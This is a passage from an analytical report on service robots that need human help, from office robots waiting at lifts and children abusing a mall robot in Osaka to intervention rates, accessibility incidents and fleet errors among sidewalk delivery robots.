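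In a two-week trial, one CoBot completed 140 tasks for people in the building, such as carrying a printout or delivering a spoken message. The work took 9 hours 13 minutes. The robot spent almost a third of that time waiting for people to respond: 62 minutes for help with the lift, 78 minutes for the people who had booked the robot, and 36 minutes for someone to move out of its way.

If nobody is at the lift, the robot can keep waiting or fetch somebody from an office. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, asked 50 people what it should do. Most said it should try the lift first, because anyone there would be pressing the buttons anyway. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help. Their willingness also depended significantly on how recently and how often the robot had already asked them. If nobody else was at the lift,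 69% would help again within eight hours, but only 47% would if they found someone there who could have helped.

The robot therefore goes to the lift and waits for about as long as it would expect to take to fetch someone. If fetching takes three minutes, it waits three minutes and then leaves, so even in the worst case it should need only about twice as long as if it had gone straight to an office. It then picks the office with the lowest expected cost. In simplified form:

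cost = travel + p × (interruption + walk back) + (1 − p) × penalty

Here p is the chance that the occupant is in and agrees to help, and the penalty accounts for having to try somewhere else. Suppose one office is a minute away with p = 0.5, another is two minutes away with p = 0.9, an interruption counts as one minute and the penalty as ten. The total is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 for the nearer office and 2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.7 for the farther one, so the robot goes to the farther one. The full version also includes the chance that the helper is unnecessary or does not know what to do. The robot uses a fixed penalty because working out every possible second and third choice would take too long.

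In simulation, this method found help faster than waiting at the lift but more slowly than going straight to an office. Compared with going straight to an office, it disturbed half as many offices when someone used the lift every five minutes, and a fifth fewer when someone used it every ten.

In the real building, the robot at first waited only a minute on average at the lift, over 66 tasks that involved more than one floor, because curious people were following it around. Veloso and colleagues' two-week trial also had 66 such tasks, so these are probably the same ones, and novelty partly explains its finding that people helped willingly. By the time Rosenthal and Veloso tried the new method, interest had faded and the average wait at the lift was 190 seconds. They consider this an improvement on the five to ten minutes they would expect if the robot only waited for help. But the 190 seconds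 appears to cover only the time before the robot left to find someone, not the trip to the office and back.

### A thousand kilometres in short trips

Biswas and Veloso (2016) report in *The 1,000-km Challenge* that the four CoBots covered 1,006 km in 3,199 runs between May 2011 and November 2014. In 94% of the runs, no operator had to correct the robot's estimate of its position. A new localisation method, which used chairs and other unmapped objects as temporary reference points, raised the average distance between corrections from 4.8 to 8.1 km.

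These runs were short, averaging about 310 metres and 24 minutes, and the CoBots could not charge themselves. The STRANDS robots averaged 2.7 km and 58 hours per run. The CoBots' record is therefore good evidence that a robot can keep track of its position over years of changes to a building, but it provides little evidence of whether a robot can run for a month without a restart. The record also covers only position corrections, not lift rides, blocked corridors or broken parts.

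More than 80% of the corrections came within the first 500 metres of a run. Biswas and Veloso mostly blame operators who entered an inaccurate starting position. But the average run was shorter than 500 metres, so most corrections would have come that early whatever the cause.

The team could make such counts because the robots logged their motor commands, position estimates, detected people and operator interventions. Every night one script copied the logs to a server, and another extracted the place and time of each intervention and emailed the developers a summary. The robots logged interventions only when operators made them through the touchscreen or the web page, so somebody moving a chair out of the way would not have been counted.

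An occupant once blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes. The robot detected the boxes only as an obstacle, stopped, and emailed the team. The developers treated the boxes as a complaint about noise, which the robot could not have resolved by retrying or reversing, and made the robots drive more slowly past that occupant's office.

### Attendants on site

All these methods start only after the software detects a failure. The university front-desk robot froze and overheated without its software noticing. Attendants nearby usually reset it quickly, but that day nobody had supervised it for several hours. A check that its programs were running might have passed, since its arms were still moving. STRANDS gives every task a maximum duration and stops or restarts any behaviour that overruns. A similar limit on conversations might have detected the freeze within minutes.

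Porfirio and colleagues' review of 36 papers on robot wranglers shows that much of this work still consists of watching the robot. Sixteen papers describe attendants who monitor it continuously or at set intervals, and only three describe attendants who respond to a particular event. Fourteen describe one person doing the job alone, and six describe a team. Only four mention diagnosing and fixing faults. This surprised the reviewers, who had done a lot of troubleshooting themselves and suspect that researchers leave it out of their papers.

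A robot in a Japanese hat shop had two kinds of attendant. A local staff member, usually with no background in robotics, kept people safe, stopped the robot if a child ran towards it, and used a manual to deal with common errors. A remote expert handled problems the manual didn't cover, such as a loose sensor cable. When the expert couldn't find the cause quickly, they gave the local attendant a temporary fix while they searched the logs. This arrangement needs fewer experts on site, but somebody still has to stand near the robot.

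### Who does the unplanned work

Some people become attendants without anyone appointing them. At the Hirshhorn museum in Washington, security guards ended up watching over a humanoid robot as well as the art. Visitors were so curious about its hands that they eventually broke them. Only two of the 36 papers describe people who fell into the role this way. Porfirio and colleagues contrast two views of such work. In Björling and Riek's view, users who look after a robot themselves gain more control over it. Riek and Irani see the work as invisible and thankless labour. Both can be true, but users gain that control only if they have the time and training to look after the robot.

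Endurance measurements can also hide this work. Total system lifetime restarts when an expert has to step in unasked, but not when a receptionist or nurse pushes the robot away from a wall. The 28-day run therefore lasted that long without an expert rescue, but people in the office may have helped the robot many times. Hawes and colleagues count 325 recovery attempts after bumps in the two 2015 trials, but they do not record who responded or what that person was doing at the time.

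People who helped the CoBots could also use them. More than a hundred people in the building registered to use the robot, so someone who held the lift door in the morning could have it deliver a package in the afternoon. Museum guards and the shop workers in Seoul who load delivery robots between customers get no such benefit.

Staff can also refuse a robot, and *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes two places that at first turned down a multilingual talking robot. At a university's student services centre, the management changed twice, and the new managers cancelled the trial shortly before it was due to start in January 2024. The team won them over after several months of meetings. It showed them videos and every dialogue the robot might hold, and explained that the robot needed only a table from the centre.

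At a Scottish charity for refugees and asylum seekers, staff could not imagine how the robot would fit in among volunteers and visitors at a busy drop-in service. They became more positive after seeing it work, but asked to have it in the lounge, where people could choose whether to approach it. A manager had suggested using it to enrol people in English courses, but staff were reluctant to give it access to their database and the colleges did not cooperate. The robot now explains how to use a bicycle rental scheme instead, because many visitors found the scheme's English instructions difficult.

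Ashkenazi and colleagues write about getting permission but do not measure how much work the robot made for staff afterwards. Permission still matters to that work, because a robot that asks people nearby for help as a last resort depends on their goodwill, and staff who never wanted it have little reason to respond. Porfirio and colleagues recommend mapping out who will do each part of the work before a robot arrives. In a care home, that would include deciding who pushes the robot free when it gets stuck while staff are serving lunch.

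## Children who block and hit a robot in an Osaka shopping mall

When their path was blocked, the office robots waited, reversed and asked people nearby to let them through. These responses don't help when people are blocking the robot on purpose. In a study published in 2015, Dražen Brščić and colleagues addressed this problem in an Osaka shopping mall, where children stood in a robot's way, insulted it and sometimes hit it. They used recorded encounters to predict when children would become abusive, and programmed the robot to leave before that happened.

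IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a remotely operated Robovie 2 that patrolled the mall. The robot politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and if they stayed, it went off in the opposite direction. 49 range sensors tracked people over about 900 square metres of floor. The team labelled 185 interactions and judged 19 of them to be abusive.

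### What counts as abuse

The abuse took three forms. Some children persistently blocked the robot. Some used bad language, including one who called it an idiot eight times. Others kicked and punched it, bent the joints of its arms and head, or, in a couple of cases, hit it on the head with a bottle.

Violence is easy to recognise, but blocking can look like play. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes the definition of abuse that Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues used when they interviewed children in the same mall. An action was abusive if it could be "interpreted as" an infringement of the robot's role or its human-like characteristics and the child repeated it frequently. If a child stands in front of the robot for a minute, an observer has to decide whether the child is stopping it from doing its job or waiting to see what it does next.

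Other researchers use different definitions. Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010), in *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, define "bullying" as improper and violent behaviour intended to cause damage or impede the robot. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) defines abuse as actions that resemble aggression between people. A curious child who keeps getting in the way could be abusive under the Osaka definition but not under the other two, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

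Agreement between coders in Osaka was 0.714, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable, but because abuse was rare, it still leaves considerable doubt about which interactions were abusive. For example, if two coders had each judged 19 of the 185 interactions abusive, a score of about 0.71 would mean that they agreed on 14 of those cases and that each had chosen five others that the other coder considered harmless. The predictions of a model trained on such labels would reflect where the coders drew the line as well as how the children behaved.

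### Predicting abuse from company and time

Brščić and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. It uses the number of other children present and the length of the interaction so far:

score = 0.5935 × other children + 0.003218 × seconds − 3.084

probability of abuse = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score)

With three other children after 30 seconds, the score is 1.78 + 0.10 − 3.08, or about −1.21, which gives a probability of 0.23. The same calculation for other cases gives:

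| Other children | Seconds so far | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.230 |

The paper prints 0.048 for one other child at 30 seconds, but its coefficients give 0.084 for that case and 0.048 for a child who is alone. Its other two examples, for three children at 30 seconds and one at 200, are correct, so this looks like an error in the text, not the model. It is still worth correcting because the printed figure is little more than half the model's estimate of the risk from a pair of children.

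Each additional child raises the odds of abuse by 81%, about as much as three additional minutes, which raise the odds by 21% each. This is useful for a robot because it can count the children around it immediately but would have to wait to learn how long they will stay.

The effect of time is also harder to interpret, because persistence is part of what makes blocking count as abusive, so longer encounters are more likely to be labeled that way. Some of the time coefficient of 0.003218 may reflect this definition rather than a change in the children's mood. Nineteen abusive cases are few for estimating two effects, and all come from one building. A mall next door to a school, or one where security guards pass every few minutes, would need its own coefficients.

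### Choosing where to go

The formula gives the risk at one moment. To choose a route, the robot also needs to predict where the children and everybody else will be a little later, so the team used a simulator of pedestrian behaviour. The software could then apply the formula to the predicted situation and move the robot away before abuse started.

Suppose the robot can turn into a quiet corridor or go back to a busy atrium. If four children gather around it in the corridor in the simulation, each has three companions and the risk after 30 seconds is 23%. If only two children are likely to be near it in the atrium, the risk is 8.4%, so the atrium is the better choice even if the robot has just come from there.

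The children mostly became abusive when they were in groups with no adult nearby. According to IEEE Spectrum, the system also took account of how crowded the area was and whether people were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a more crowded place or a taller person, so that an adult could step in.

Height is a simple substitute for age, and measuring it doesn't require camera images of children's faces. But the rule would treat short adults and many people in wheelchairs as children. A robot that gives directions or carries goods should not drive away from these people, so the rule would need an exception before anyone used it in a public service.

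The robot suffered less abuse in the mall when it used the planner. However, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), two of whom had worked on the escape study, acknowledge in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the robot had to interrupt its task to escape, so abuse still disrupted its work. Counting only abusive incidents would favour a robot that stayed beside a security guard all day. A fair test would also measure how far the robot patrolled or how many customers it served.

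An early escape also affects children who mean no harm. A robot that left at a predicted risk of 23% would abandon roughly three harmless groups for every abusive one it avoided, and curious children may be the very visitors a shopping mall wants a robot to attract.

### Why the children did it

Over 13 days, Nomura and colleagues obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot, including by physical contact. Most said they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed what they were doing. Some had copied other children. Salvini and colleagues saw a similar mix of extreme curiosity and frequent aggression among young people at a public robot demonstration in South Korea.

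IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% of the children interviewed in Osaka described the robot as human-like and only 13% as machine-like, and that half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. These answers are a reason not to rely on a lifelike design to protect a robot. They do not show that a human-like appearance encourages abuse, because the team interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Those who walked past may have found it just as human-like. Young children questioned by an adult straight after hitting something may also say whatever seems expected.

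Observation gives firmer evidence on the influence of other children. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, followed nine children from first seeing a robot to leaving it, and divided the process into four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They checked this sequence against 12 hours of data on 522 children, and 40 hours that included 363 children who had physically abused the robot. If those 40 hours were typical, about nine children an hour hit or kicked the robot.

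Children were more likely to approach the robot when others were present, and more likely to abuse it mildly or physically if another child had already done the same. The most serious attacks were associated with joint action and encouragement. These are correlations, and friends who arrive together may already share a liking for rough play. But the findings are consistent with the Osaka model, which gives a large weight to company, and they suggest intervening early. Nishiwaki and colleagues note that abuse is very hard to stop once several children have joined in, so the best time to intervene is at the first child's first act of abuse.

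Having an adult nearby seems to discourage abuse, since the Osaka children mostly turned abusive when no adult was around. A remote operator was in charge of the robot, but an operator children cannot see is unlikely to deter them.

### Asking children to stop

The simplest response is for the robot to ask the children to stop. This takes a few seconds, and the robot stays in place, ready to resume its task. But the persistent children in the mall ignored its polite requests, and Nishiwaki and colleagues conclude from earlier work that strong or emotional wording and attempts to arouse pity do not seem to help much either.

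The interviews suggest this is because a child who blocks a robot to see what it will do gets a reaction every time it speaks. The South Korean company Naver Labs had the same problem with AROUND, a mobile service robot that made warning sounds when it detected abuse. The sounds did not effectively reduce the abuse.

Adults do not always comply either. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid robot approached people who did not know they were in a study. Several of them, young adults of university age, stole from it or handled it roughly, and their responses were mixed when it asked them to stop. Nobody stole from or roughly handled the human who played the robot's part. Far more people ignored the robot than abused it. In total, 388 people ignored the robot, while 17 ignored the human.

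### Withdrawing

A robot can also respond to abuse by becoming boring. Ku, Choi and colleagues at Naver Labs and two universities built Shelly, a robot tortoise large enough for five to seven children to play with at once. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* explains that lights in the shell and movements of the head and limbs showed the robot's mood, and vibration sensors detected touches and blows. If a child hit, kicked or lifted it, Shelly pulled in its head and limbs and switched off its lights for 14 seconds.

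Whether hiding worked depended on the length of the pause. A 14-second pause significantly reduced abuse compared with not hiding at all. When the researchers shortened the pause to seven seconds, abuse went up because the children treated the hiding as a reward and hit the shell to see it again. When the pause lasted 28 seconds, they got bored and left. *Designing Shelly* (2018) therefore claims success only for a pause that reduces abuse while keeping children engaged.

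When a child hit Shelly, it hid and the game ended for everyone, so the others complained and eventually restrained whoever was responsible. Children who had met Shelly before told newcomers to pet it, not hit it. Being with other children made abuse more likely in the mall but helped to stop it here, presumably because they all wanted to keep playing.

Two conditions made this easier than it would be in a mall. The researchers told the children beforehand that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it, which nobody can do for every passer-by. Shelly was also made for play, so when it hid, the children could no longer do what they wanted with it. In contrast, a child who wants to block a cleaning or patrol robot gets what they want if it shuts down for 14 seconds.

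Jason Choi, one of the developers, suggested that a working robot could instead stop greeting people when it detects abuse and carry on with its job. That would preserve the principle with little disruption, but it assumes that people value the greeting. Choi also argued that escaping excites children's curiosity and so encourages abuse, which seems to contradict the Osaka result. Timing may explain the difference, because a robot that turns away after a child has blocked it is reacting to the child, while the Osaka planner tried to move the robot away before any abuse began.

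Withdrawal can also provoke people. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a talking robot in a cathedral that ended the conversation if visitors repeatedly strayed from questions about the building. When it did this to one group, a visitor replied with a sexist insult. This was a single incident, and the software had ended the conversation as intended. Still, the researchers had not expected the insult in a place where people usually behave respectfully.

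### Showing anger

Escaping and hiding both stop the robot from working. Nishiwaki and colleagues wanted a response that would let it stay where it was, so they tried anger. Ten members of their laboratory watched videos of the abuse in the mall and described how they would react. The team used these answers to design three kinds of anger for a Robovie robot. The furious robot turned from side to side, swung its arm and shouted "Get out of the way, now!" The quiet one looked down and spoke in a deeper but louder voice than usual, and the scolding one lectured.

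The robot had an anger score from 0 to 100, which rose by two points for each second that someone blocked the robot and fell by half a point for each second that nobody did. It showed mild anger at 65 and strong anger at 95, so starting from zero, a child had to block it for about 33 seconds to see the first and 48 to see the second. Because the score fell slowly, the robot still showed anger if a child came back soon. After 30 seconds without blocking, a score of 100 would have dropped only to 85, and five more seconds of blocking would bring the shouting back.

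Twenty-three children aged seven to nine spent six minutes with each version, including one that only repeated polite requests. Children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, a fall of 37%. Quiet and scolding anger had no significant effect. No version significantly reduced the total time that the children stood in the way, which matters more than the number of blocks when a robot has a job to finish. Some children blocked every version for a long time.

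The experiment did not closely reproduce conditions in a shopping mall. An adult working with the researchers first showed each child how to block the robot and encouraged them to try it, so the children had permission to misbehave. Each was also the only child in the room, whereas the serious trouble in Osaka came from groups. Of the 23 children, 13 said the robots' behaviour made them curious or amused them. One found the robot scary "but I wanted to hear what the robot would say". A group of children might well treat a shouting robot as entertainment.

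Frightening children is hard to defend as a way of keeping a corridor clear, even if it works in public. Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it was scary, and they ask who would be responsible if it frightened a child too much. They recommend trying other methods first and having the robot's anger build more slowly than it did in the laboratory. A mall would also have to consider how other customers would react to hearing a robot shout at a child.

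### Calling an adult, and adults who attack

An attendant can stop the first child, speak to a parent and leave the robot free to work. Nishiwaki and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that constant oversight would often defeat the purpose of using a robot. The Osaka planner avoided the need for constant oversight by moving the robot to adults who happened to be nearby. Those adults have no duty to protect it, though, and may not notice that it needs help.

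A robot might persuade bystanders to intervene. In two laboratory studies by Nishiwaki and colleagues, people were more willing to step in when the mistreated robot, or other robots nearby, reacted emotionally. Both studies used small robots and had only two people in the room. In a crowded mall, everyone may assume that somebody else will step in.

The prediction model could make supervision cheaper than employing a permanent attendant. The robot could alert a remote operator, instead of driving away, when the risk passed a set level, and the operator could check the camera images before sending a guard. At a level of 23%, about three alerts in four would be unnecessary, but checking each one would take only a glance and would not interrupt the robot's work. The guard would still have to arrive quickly, as two hundred seconds is a long time for a robot surrounded by children. The model does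 not account for help that is on its way.

Attackers are often adults, although all of this assumes they are children. Yamada and colleagues cite news reports of drunk men arrested for kicking a SoftBank robot in Japan in 2015 and for knocking over a security robot in Silicon Valley in 2017. Adults also appear to have destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, and people vandalise delivery robots. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police arrested a man in July 2026 for allegedly attacking a driverless car in East Hollywood in the early afternoon, while a bystander filmed.

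Curiosity and the influence of friends may do little to explain why a drunk man attacks a robot alone, and the Osaka formula would give such an encounter a low risk. The planner's height rule could make things worse by sending the robot towards the attacker for protection. A robot that works among adults needs other warning signs, such as the blows that Shelly's shell could detect, and a way to call someone who can come in person.

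## Delivery robots on city pavements

A delivery robot can cover several kilometres of pavement a day, and no guard or shop assistant is reliably nearby when it gets stuck. Help has to come over a mobile connection, by van or from passers-by. Some of the most detailed recent figures on how often robots need help come from Seoul, where Woowa Brothers runs delivery robots for its food platform, Baemin.

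Baemin's delivery robot service started in February 2025 with four robots around one store in Gangnam District. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that it now has more than 20 robots, which work 14 hours a day and drive over 7,000 km a month by themselves. Woowa Brothers says they cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the initial level, and one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three.

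### What the other 0.8% amounts to

If the robots travel 7,000 km a month and operators drive 0.8% of that distance, operators drive about 56 km, or roughly 93 metres per robot per day. The number of interventions depends on how far an operator drives each time. At a typical 200 metres, there would be 280 interventions a month, or about nine a day. At ten metres, just enough to get round a parked van, there would be 5,600 a month, or one every four and a half minutes of service. If each intervention took two minutes, they would occupy an operator for about 19 minutes a day in the first case and over six hours in the second, although the autonomy share by distance is 99.2% in both.

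Some interventions add no distance, such as when an operator approves a path that the robot then drives by itself, or when a passer-by lifts a wheel out of a gutter. The published figures do not show whether Woowa Brothers counts path approvals, and it probably cannot count every instance of help from passers-by.

The share of the route completed alone also doesn't show where people step in, since ten metres of remote driving in front of a turning lorry count the same as ten metres outside a shop. Remote staff are unlikely to be steering the Seoul robots through every crosswalk, despite the headline in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026). If a robot crossed one ten-metre street every 500 metres, crossings would make up 2% of its route, more than double the 0.8% on which anyone intervened. But operators could be steering it through the worst third of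 its crossings and the figure could still be 99.2%.

Interventions per delivery are a better guide to the operator's workload, and the eightfold fall is impressive. The robots also travelled 17% farther per order in October 2026 than in March 2025, so interventions per kilometre have probably fallen even more. However, Woowa Brothers does not give the starting rate, so the fall could be from eight interventions per delivery to one, or from one per delivery to one in every eight deliveries.

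A second cause of the rise from two or three robots per operator to more than 20 is a change in monitoring. Operators at first had to watch their robots on screen continuously, according to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*. By April 2026 each had more than ten robots. The monitoring system now gives operators a task only when a robot needs attention, an approach called management by exception. The whole fleet is only a little over 20 robots, so one person on duty can cover all of it. The figure of more than 20 may therefore reflect the fleet's size more than the operator's limit.

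In *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026), Woowa Brothers' head of robotics, Kim Byung-oh, says the team is still working to reduce the last 1%, partly by making the robots more reliable in bad weather. Kim also wants robots to take the deliveries that human riders avoid, including those in bad weather, so the share could fall as the service becomes more useful.

### What Starship, Serve and Coco have published

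In about 2019, when the Estonian company Starship Technologies had 200 robots, its spokesman said in *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, in Communications of the ACM, that they drove "99% autonomously". He did not say whether that meant distance or time. Starship trained its own operators and would not contract out the work. According to 전, it now has more than 3,000 robots. The 99% then and the 99.2% in Seoul now don't show that little has changed in seven years, since the two companies may count different things on very different streets.

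Serve Robotics runs more than 2,000 robots in the United States. It has published changes in its intervention rate, but BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot* found no public figure for how often Serve's deliveries need remote assistance. In December 2026 Serve announced a learned navigation model that uses laser scanners and cameras and replaces hand-written rules. Rojas reports that the early rollout cut supervisor interventions by a third overall and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places.

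A third fewer interventions should let the same operators supervise about 50% more robots, but only if Serve is reporting interventions per hour. If the figure is per kilometre, the higher speed cancels this gain, because a robot that needs two-thirds as much help per kilometre but travels one and a half times as far in an hour needs help just as often as before. The company would still benefit, because the robot would make more deliveries per intervention.

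Serve is also unclear about how closely its operators watch the robots. Serve Robotics' *Our commitments to accessibility* says both that operators are "available to step in when needed" and that they monitor the robots continuously. If each operator watched two or three robots, as operators in Seoul did at first, a fleet of 2,000 would need about 670 to 1,000 operators on duty when all the robots were out. Presumably software does most of the monitoring.

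Coco Robotics publishes no rates either. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, its chief AI scientist, Zhou (2025), writes that human operators monitor the robots remotely and intervene or give guidance when a robot is uncertain. Coco is developing software that learns from each intervention, so that robots can later handle similar situations alone. This gives a company a reason to keep its operators in-house. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, told Communications of the ACM that a company that outsources this work loses direct knowledge of when its robots need help.

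The same article gives an estimate for indoor robots. Cognicept, a Singapore start-up that rescued other firms' robots remotely, estimated that it took 300 to 500 robots to keep one operator fully employed. Its first customer's robots worked in hotels, on smooth floors with staff nearby. The estimate may be generous, since Cognicept was selling the service, but it is more than ten times the Seoul figure, so a fan-out from one setting should not be assumed to hold in another.

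### Four kinds of help

When a pavement robot cannot continue, four kinds of help are available. A company would normally try the first three in order of increasing cost, then the fourth, which costs it nothing.

| Help | What it can do | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's advice | Approve a path round a parked bicycle | The robot has no usable path, or cannot move |
| Remote driving | Back the robot out of a dead end | The video lags, the connection drops or a wheel is off the ground |
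| Field crew | Lift the robot, repair it or take it away | The crew is across town |
| Passer-by | Push the robot free or move the bicycle | Nobody is near, willing or strong enough |

*Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), by Serve's head of safety, explains how the company responds when a robot is blocked or hits something. If a robot recognises that it cannot get through, it alerts a remote supervisor, who gives it "corrective guidance". If it detects an impact, it reports the event immediately. A remote supervisor reviews the report and may pass it to an incident team, which decides whether to send someone to collect the robot. Before the robot goes back to work, Serve looks for the root cause and makes any changes it thinks necessary.

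Remote help is too slow to be the main protection against a collision. In an interview from about 2022, reproduced in Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics' new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist*, Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, argued that relying on operators for safety would require "100% reliable LTE networks and 100% mistake-free operators". Neither exists, so the robot has to avoid people and stop by itself, and the operator deals with what happens afterwards.

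A remote operator also cannot physically move a robot. At one wedding, a drunk guest took a hotel delivery robot up in the lift to show to friends. Cognicept's operator saw what had happened through the camera but had to tell hotel staff where to fetch the robot. On a pavement, the operator has no staff nearby to call, and the field crew may be half an hour away. A passer-by often reaches the robot before the crew does, although the company prefers to use passers-by only as a last resort.

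### A stop on a kerb ramp

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship robot standing on the kerb ramp she needed. The lights were about to change and she was still in the road. She described the encounter that year in a CityLab essay, *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, and the university paused its trial of the robots.

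A ramp may be a wheelchair user's only way off the road, so a robot stopped there can leave them exposed to traffic coming from behind. Someone on foot would have stepped up onto the kerb beside this robot. By the usual measures, little had gone wrong, because the robot was stationary and had hit nobody.

A safety analysis can miss this hazard if it covers only what the robot does to people directly. Serve's framework, which comes from the study of how injuries happen, covers three ways energy can reach a human body: collision, heat, and electrical or chemical energy. A robot parked on a ramp involves none of these. Serve has separate commitments on access, including one to keep to clear, wide paths, but the Pittsburgh case suggests that the safety analysis should also cover blocked escape routes.

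Supervision would not have helped much either. A robot waiting for a gap in the traffic has no fault to report, so an operator who receives tasks only when a robot needs help would never have looked. Even an operator who was watching would have had only a few seconds to notice the wheelchair, understand the problem and back the robot away. The problem has to be prevented in advance, through the robot's map. The software can mark ramps, crossing exits and narrow gaps as places where a robot may pass but not wait, and have it stand to one side until it can cross in one go.

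A robot can still break down on a ramp, so it also needs a way to get off it quickly, usually by reversing. Until recently, Baemin's robots had a partial blind spot directly behind them. Kim says this caused no great trouble because they nearly always drive forwards. The new model has a rear camera and stops more quietly. The old brakes engaged with a loud clunk that could startle pedestrians, so the motors now hold the robot still and the brakes engage only when necessary.

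### A robot that yielded into someone's path

Serve's robots are supposed to give way to wheelchairs and other mobility aids, or leave the pavement rather than make anyone move. In September 2025, one of them moved across in front of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, as he rode a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, then stopped abruptly and made contact with the scooter, according to Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*. Chaney filmed it and said the jolt could have knocked him over if he had been on crutches.

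Rojas says the robot bumped into the scooter repeatedly. Serve says that the robot did not reverse, that nobody was controlling it remotely, and that it made a fail-safe stop after misreading what a pedestrian meant to do. According to the company, the system for predicting intentions and yielding "instead caused the robot to impede their way".

A delivery robot and a scooter rider can both move to the same side, as two people sometimes do in a corridor. Suppose the robot predicts that the scooter will pass on the left, and moves right to make room. If the rider is also heading right, the robot is now in the way. It detects a person too close, and its safety rule makes it stop. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they leave a stationary robot directly in front of a moving scooter.

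Better brakes make it more likely that someone behind a delivery robot will run into it when it stops. Streeter says that Serve's robots brake at about half the acceleration of gravity, to match pedestrians and bicycles. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, such a robot stops in about 23 centimetres. Streeter also says that people take up to one second to respond to a signal, or up to two if distracted. A scooter rider at the same speed can therefore travel 1.5 metres, or 3 if distracted, before starting to brake. A rider who takes that long will hit a robot that cuts in one metre ahead and brakes this hard.

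A yielding rule therefore has to cover the robot's sideways movement as well as its speed. When the robot is unsure which way someone is going, it should slow down early and keep to its path, so that the other person can choose a side. It should never cross in front of anyone at less than their stopping distance. This will make robots slower among crowds, a real drawback for a company that has just raised its speeds there by 50%. The December announcement, as Rojas reports it, gives no figures on contacts with pedestrians or on how often robots get in people's way. Fewer interventions would not reveal either, because a robot can get into trouble without an operator's involvement, as the one in West Hollywood did.

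Serve promised technical improvements and a council to bring in the views of disabled people. It says it reviews complaints using internal logs, any available video and the accounts of those involved. In this case, the dispute over whether the robot bumped the scooter once or several times became public because the person affected had a camera running, unlike most people who have to swerve round a robot.

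### An error across the fleet

On 31 August 2026 a woman running in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots crowding the pavement. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that the company apologised and said a deployment error had made several robots change their routes at once as they left their station for the day.

Coco did not explain the error further, but the account points to a failure that a check on any single robot would miss. Each robot may have had a valid route and kept a safe distance from everything around it. The problem was that several had the same route at the same time. Robots that treat each other as obstacles can also hold each other up. At a Japanese hotel that got rid of half its 240 robots, the luggage robots could not pass one another in the corridors.

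Robots stuck in the same jam also need the operator at the same time, as the guide robots in Japan sometimes did. If six robots jam together and the operator takes two minutes to free each one, the last waits ten minutes for help.

Simple fleet-wide checks would make such a jam less likely. The dispatch software could release robots from the station one at a time, cap the number on any stretch of pavement, and reject route changes that would send many robots to the same place. Operators also need a command to hold all robots that have not yet left the station, so that they can stop a jam growing before they deal with the robots already in it. New software should go to a few robots first. These measures delay some deliveries, but a company that sends out robots from one door every morning can predict where they will bunch up.

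A runner could go round the Chicago cluster. Someone in a wheelchair may have to go down a kerb and into a lane of traffic to get past it, and a blind pedestrian may not notice it until their cane hits it.

### Warning people about a stopped robot

Companies have begun to help disabled pedestrians deal with robots. Serve's robots carry a customer service number in braille and raised lettering, staffed during operating hours. They also make sounds, developed with blind people, to help pedestrians who cannot see a robot follow where it is. Both features are useful, but a phone call does not help a person stuck in a crossing, and a blind pedestrian has to find the robot before reading the number on it. The sound matters most when the robot has broken down, so it should not depend on the same computer or battery as the rest of the robot.

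Data from Coco's delivery robots could give blind pedestrians earlier warning of obstacles. Fortune (2026) reports on a possible link between Coco and BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. BlindSquare's founder, whom Fortune names as Pirttimaa, lives in Finland, where badly parked electric scooters are a hazard, and points out that delivery robots run into the same obstacles. If the robots shared the obstacles they found, the app could tell a blind user that a scooter was ahead.

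The same channel could also carry the robots' positions. A company can locate its own stopped robot far more reliably than a scooter somebody has left somewhere, and could publish the robot's position within seconds. This would directly help only people who use the app, but it would also give cities a record of how long each robot blocked a pavement, which none of the published autonomy figures include.

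### Strangers who free stuck robots

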